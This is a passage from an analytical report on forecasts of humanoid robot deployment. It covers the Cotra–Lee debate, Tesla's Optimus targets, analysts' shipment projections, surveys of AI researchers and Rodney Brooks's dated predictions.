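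Cotra agrees that robots' bodies may be inadequate and asks whether good hands are technically impossible or just unprofitable so far. She also suggests that AI might bypass today's robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks such machines might take decades to develop. Neither reply addresses the motor that fails every week, and there is still almost no public data on how long humanoid robots last in daily work.

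Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades. This is because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the specialists' work is profitable. Cotra also argues that future AI should be much better at working out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. Lee doubts that automating the work would be so profitable, since replacing the staff would save wages but might not make a factory faster. Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips. Lee accepts that more factories would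 be profitable, but suspects that the need for the specialists' knowledge makes them hard to build elsewhere.

Cotra's case is stronger if AI works in the factories for years while the specialists are still there. Learning by trial and error alone would be slow because an advanced wafer takes about three months to make, although measurements during production reveal some mistakes sooner.

**Cheap machines paired with people.** For most tasks, Lee expects a specialised robot to be cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. The specialised robot can do 90% of a job if a person brings it the parts, and later perhaps 95% to 99%. The rest of the work would still need people in many places, for example to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole or pull a cable through a crawl space.

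Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this remaining work, much as AI did with mental tasks. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but broadly trained models then learned to code, write essays and answer questions at around the same time. Lee's approach would seriously hinder self-sufficiency but would hinder production much less. If machines did 99% of the work, people could make up to 100 times as many robots as by hand.

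Lee and Cotra come closest to agreement on AI that directs people. Lee thinks AI could in principle run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do all the work at a reasonable cost. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee estimates that millions to hundreds of millions of people would be needed, because the work is so spread out.

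### What would change their minds

Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving over the next two or three years. She would also like to see measurements of robot hands and of the number of humanoids made. Most of all, she wants someone to map the work people do in TSMC's factories, power plants and the rest of AI production, and to track how many of those people the AI systems still need. If that number did not fall, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected.

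Lee would move his dates earlier if the number of humanoids rose quickly while they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still poor. People could redesign many machines to suit clumsy robots, for example by fitting bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports each position. DeepMind's robot models improved substantially within months, so software has not stalled. Humanoid shipments roughly tripled, but Lee's test also requires robots worth repairing and using for ordinary work, and there is little sign of these yet.

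### Chip factories and power plants need labour too

Robots could also affect how quickly the number of AI workers grows. People build the data centres, power lines and chip factories that AI depends on, and repair their equipment. If robots arrive late, a shortage of physical labour could slow the growth of computing power.

In the slower of the two earlier spending projections, investment in AI computing grows from $0.5 trillion in 2026 to about $3.3 trillion in 2030. If half of that ultimately paid for labour at $8 to $25 per hour, it would pay for roughly 5 to 16 million workers in 2026 and 33 to 102 million in 2030. These estimates are probably too high, because much of the money becomes profit for chip companies. But even a quarter as many workers would include large numbers of electricians and chip engineers, who take years to train.

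Slow robot production would make little difference to the earliest dates when AI workers could outnumber people. In the middle case, there is enough computing power for 8.3 billion AI workers by January 2028, and most of the chips would come from factories that already exist or are being built. Better algorithms also increase the number of AI workers without new buildings.

Physical labour matters much more if each AI worker needs a lot of computing. In this heavy case, the number of AI workers reaches 8.3 billion in December 2031 only if computing capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold per year. If a shortage of construction workers and technicians helped slow growth to 1.5-fold per year from 2028, the date would move to 2040.

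Even without robots, AI could ease the shortage by guiding less experienced workers, planning construction and diagnosing faults. Factory robots could help make transformers and cooling equipment. Installing this equipment on a building site is harder for a robot than sorting parts on a production line, because the surroundings change every day and a mistake can injure someone. People will probably still do most of the installation for years after robots become common in factories.

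## Dated forecasts for widely deployed robots

Companies that plan to mass-produce humanoid robots give dates in the late 2020s. Market analysts expect makers to ship about one or two million a year in the early to mid-2030s, and forecasts of a billion robots are for 2040 or 2050. These dates conflict less than they seem to because they refer to very different numbers of robots. None is a forecast of when robots will do most of the world's physical work.

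### Company targets for the late 2020s

Tesla has the largest dated plan. It began producing its Optimus humanoid in October 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be 1.04 million a year, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would match the world's 2026 output of humanoids every two and a half weeks.

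Musk lowered expectations when he presented the plan. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 and told investors not to count on large sales that year. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and whichever is in shortest supply will limit output. The hands are the hardest part to get right because they need custom gears and must be durable. Tesla has not published how many robots it has built, and *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (Infobae, 2026) reports that it has not set a price.

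Tesla plans to put its first robots, 10,000 to 20,000 of them, in what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and produce training data instead of doing paid work. Even a fleet of that size would need 6 to 12 years to close Goldberg's data gap, so Tesla's output could grow a lot before any customer has a useful robot.

Musk's previous targets were much too early. In July 2024, he hoped Tesla would produce robots in high volume for other companies in 2026, and in January 2025 he told investors that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. NDTV (2026) reports that Tesla ranked ninth in 2025 shipments. Together with Omdia's totals for the whole market and for AgiBot, that rank implies that Tesla shipped at most about 1,000 robots.

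If the new target also slips by one to two years, Tesla would be building a million robots a year around 2029. Together with other makers' output, that could satisfy the weakest meaning of "widely deployed", millions of robots shipped per year. But even Tesla's long-term plans would not produce a stock of 100 million. The Fremont line and a second one in Texas have a combined planned capacity of 11 million a year. If each robot lasts five years, the number in service would level off at 55 million.

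*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites an even more ambitious forecast, from the chief executive of a humanoid company, that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. World output would have to nearly quadruple every year from 2026, and every robot would have to go to an American home, even though the US bans Chinese humanoids. Robots in Life's *Market Intelligence*, a compilation of other firms' forecasts, attributes a forecast of the same 10%, but for 2050, to the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

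All these targets rest mainly on what companies intend to build, so they are evidence of investment but offer little evidence that customers will want the robots. Tesla also has a strong incentive to sound optimistic. Its quarterly profit fell 43% from a year earlier, and Optimus is reportedly an important part of how it presents its future growth.

### Analysts' forecasts for 2030 to 2036

Market analysts rely more on orders, prices and reports from suppliers, and their forecasts have been changing quickly. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later doubled the forecast to 28,000, and by the start of July it had raised it to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). For 2030, the bank forecasts 446,000. According to NDTV, these figures include only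 sales to customers, not prototypes or robots that makers keep for their own use.

Other firms forecast worldwide shipments. For 2030, IDC forecasts 750,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. For 2035, Omdia forecasts 2.6 million and Goldman Sachs 1.4 million, the latter according to Robots in Life. The research firm Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000 that year, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Malinga reports that IDTechEx forecasts almost 1.8 million by 2036 for car manufacturing, logistics and homes.

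The table shows what each forecast implies if shipments start at 50,000 in 2026 and grow at a constant rate. The last column extends that rate until makers have built 100 million robots in total. None of the firms makes this extrapolation itself.

| Forecaster | Yearly shipments | Growth per year | Total built by then | Total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 446,000 in 2030 | 1.7-fold | 1.0 million | 2039 |
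| IDC | 750,000 in 2030 | 2.0-fold | 1.5 million | 2037 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million in 2030 | 2.2-fold | 2.1 million | 2035 |
| Interact Analysis | 700,000 in 2035 | 1.3-fold | 2.6 million | 2048 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.4 million in 2035 | 1.4-fold | 4.4 million | 2044 |
| Omdia | 2.6 million in 2035 | 1.6-fold | 7.2 million | 2041 |
| IDTechEx | 1.8 million in 2036 | 1.4-fold | 5.9 million | 2044 |

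The highest total is only about 7% of 100 million, so these forecasts meet at most the weakest definition of "widely deployed", and several do not meet it until after 2036. The dates in the last column are probably too early for some firms. IDTechEx, for example, expects growth to slow towards 2036. If shipments levelled off at 1.8 million a year and robots lasted five years, no more than nine million would ever be in service at once.

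Adding other kinds of robots does not close the gap. ABI Research's *The Robotics Market Unveiled* forecasts nearly 13 million robots in circulation by 2030, including industrial arms and mobile robots. (That total evidently excludes household vacuum cleaners.)

The forecasters disagree most about when ordinary economic demand will drive sales. Interact Analysis thinks current sales depend on subsidies, partnerships and small trials, and puts the commercial turning point in 2032. IDTechEx expects car factories to buy first because their tasks are more standardised and labour is expensive, followed by warehouses and, much later, homes. Morgan Stanley's forecast doesn't seem to require cheap robots. Its market estimates of $2 billion for 2026 and $15 billion for 2030 imply that the average price will fall by only about a sixth, from about $40,000 to $34,000, while unit sales grow ninefold.

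All of these firms have a commercial interest in the robot industry. Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money and when clients trade those companies' shares, and research firms sell their reports to the industry. This is a reason to distrust high forecasts, though so far their short-term forecasts have mostly been too low.

Humanoid shipments could also pass a million partly because the word "humanoid" comes to cover more machines. Brooks expects makers to replace legs with wheels and five-fingered hands with grippers or suction cups, but still call the robots humanoids. The broader meaning would matter little for physical work, since a wheeled robot with grippers may be more useful in a warehouse than one that walks, but it would make shipments hard to compare with forecasts from 2026.

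### A billion robots by 2040 or 2050

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla gives one of the earliest dates for a very large number of robots. Global HR Community's *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024) quotes him as saying that there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040, doing work such as farming and assembly. Output would have to double every year until then. That is possible in principle, but Khosla says only that it "could" happen, and he invests in technology companies.

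Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion humanoids by 2050, according to Robots in Life, with 302 million in China and 78 million in the United States. This requires growth of a little under 50% a year for more than two decades. Electric car sales grew about that fast over 12 years. Only about 10% of US households would have a humanoid, so most of the 78 million would have to be in workplaces. That means more than one workplace robot for every three people in today's US labour force.

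The 2050 forecast is roughly compatible with Lee's view that going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots in use takes 10 to 20 years. The prototype would then have to exist by some time between 2030 and 2040. To meet Khosla's date, it would have to exist by some time between 2020 and 2030, and the first half of that period has passed without one.

A billion robots is the upper end of the middle definition of "widely deployed". Even if Morgan Stanley's forecast is right, people would still do most physical and face-to-face work in 2050 if the robots could do only half of the physical tasks they encountered.

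Forecasts this far ahead are based on very little data. They depend on guesses about how many homes and workplaces will eventually want a robot, and small changes in the assumed growth rate move the date by many years. The estimates of the potential humanoid market that Global HR Community collects range from $38 billion (Goldman Sachs) to $24 trillion (the investment firm Ark Invest), a factor of more than 600. Some of that range must come from different years and definitions, but it gives an idea of how little the evidence narrows the forecasts.

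### Surveys about what machines will be able to do

Surveys of AI researchers ask what machines will be able to do, not how many robots will be in use. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the researchers' combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without disruption. Those tasks include physical ones, so this forecast is more relevant to robots than the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI, which covers only non-physical work.

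Survey respondents also estimated a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Full automation here means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

The two dates are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do all the tasks in every occupation. Respondents may have thought of social obstacles when they read about occupations, or may have found it harder to imagine a whole job disappearing than a list of tasks. Either way, the wording of the question affects the date more than most disagreements about robots do. The dates also change between surveys. The 50% date for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next one.

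Both questions are about when suitable machines could exist, and they exclude the time needed to build hundreds of millions of them. Wide deployment in the strongest sense would therefore come even later than 2047.

Metaculus forecasts also don't show when robots will be widely deployed. In July 2026, forecasters' central date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second system must pass harder tests, including one in which it controls a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. A single robot could pass that test in a laboratory even if it were too expensive to deploy widely. The four-year gap roughly indicates how much later forecasters expect physical skills, although the other tests account for some of it.

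The public has tended to expect machines with broadly human-level abilities earlier than experts have. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which Americans gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by 2026. In a separate study from 2018, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. The 2026 date looks too early, since no existing system can do the full range of physical and mental work. But a 50% forecast allows for the event not happening, so one miss is little evidence of how good the forecasters were.

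### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks has the longest public record of dated robot forecasts. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many predict that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared several of these correct before their dates arrived because he saw no realistic chance of the events happening sooner.

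| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Progress on jointed hands has been very slow |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet; both product dates may be too early |
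| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Much further away than 2028 |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | None in use this decade |

In 2025, he added a prediction about humanoids for the next ten years. He expects deployed robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve markedly. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. A humanoid that loses power can fall on someone, and a robot light enough to be safe is too weak to support an elderly person.

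Brooks relies mainly on his experience of building and selling robots, including 55 million household cleaning robots. One of his upper-body factory humanoids ran for 35,236 hours, well over the 25,000 needed for five years of heavy use, before its owner shut it down in 2025. However, it did not have to balance on legs. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that could compete with humanoids.

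He considers his predictions mostly accurate and, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is impressive, given that many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, but the form of his predictions makes them easy to get right. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2029, in 2129 or never. His record is good evidence that he can recognise dates that are too early, but much weaker evidence about when the robots will arrive. Predictions with a latest date are riskier, and he has had trouble with those. For example, he expected suborbital tourist flights to be more than weekly by 2026, and they are not.

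Some results also depend on strict definitions. Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not exist in a major US city before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he admitted "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. That is a fair point about autonomy, but many passengers would say that the service had arrived eight years early. Robots could likewise spread before they meet Brooks's standard if customers are satisfied with machines that need help a few times a day.

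He was also surprised by how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew. The total rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. If the total number of humanoids ever built grew at that rate from about 70,000 at the end of 2026, it would pass 100 million in 2049. Electric car sales have grown faster, so 38% is not an upper limit, but it would still be unusual for humanoid production to keep doubling every year into the late 2030s.

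### How earlier forecasts turned out

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for robots that have to work around people. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about them that industry executives and others made around 2017. Eighteen had target dates up to 2025, and by his scoring none had come true by January 2026. He is strict about remote help, which probably makes the result look worse, but the predicted dates were clearly far too early.

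Waymo has expanded gradually, even since its cars became good enough to carry paying passengers. It operated in five US metropolitan areas in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If the number keeps doubling each year, it will pass 50 in 2029. Waymo had only about 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to a count that Brooks cites. Most large cities could absorb many times that number, so demand was probably not the limit.

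Tesla's robotaxis have followed a similar pattern to Optimus. In October 2025, Musk said that Tesla would have 500 in Austin by the end of the year. A month later, the plan was to double the fleet to about 60. In October 2026, ETV Bharat quoted a statement in which Tesla claimed nearly two million miles without supervision, eight times as many as a quarter earlier. At 50,000 miles per taxi per year, 40 taxis would drive that far in a year. Musk's date was wrong, but the service eventually started to grow quickly.

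Forecasts of humanoid shipments have erred in the opposite direction:

- In October 2024, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast 1,000 shipments worldwide in 2025. Even the strictest count for that year is 7,000.
- In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 for 2030. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped that many in the first nine months of 2026.
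- Morgan Stanley's January forecast of 14,000 Chinese shipments in 2026 was already too low by the middle of the year.

Sceptics of the industry have made the same kind of mistake. In *why we were wrong about humanoids*, State of AI reviews its prediction that investment would trail off because companies could not find useful work for their robots. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI thinks its doubts about deployment may still prove right, but that it was wrong to assume investors would wait for useful robots before investing more.

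The forecasts of sales and of abilities probably erred in different directions because most buyers so far, such as performers and researchers, can use a robot that is slow and often fails. Sales could therefore grow even though robots did not learn to care for elderly people or deliver packages. Robots have also sometimes gained abilities earlier than forecast, as Holson found with his household challenges, but mostly in unreliable demonstrations.

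Analysts' forecasts for the 2030s could be too low again if humanoids become useful in factories. If makers reached Omdia's 2035 figure four years early, as they did with its 2030 figure, they would ship 2.6 million robots in 2031. The total built since the start of 2026 would then be about 4.7 million, still less than 5% of 100 million.
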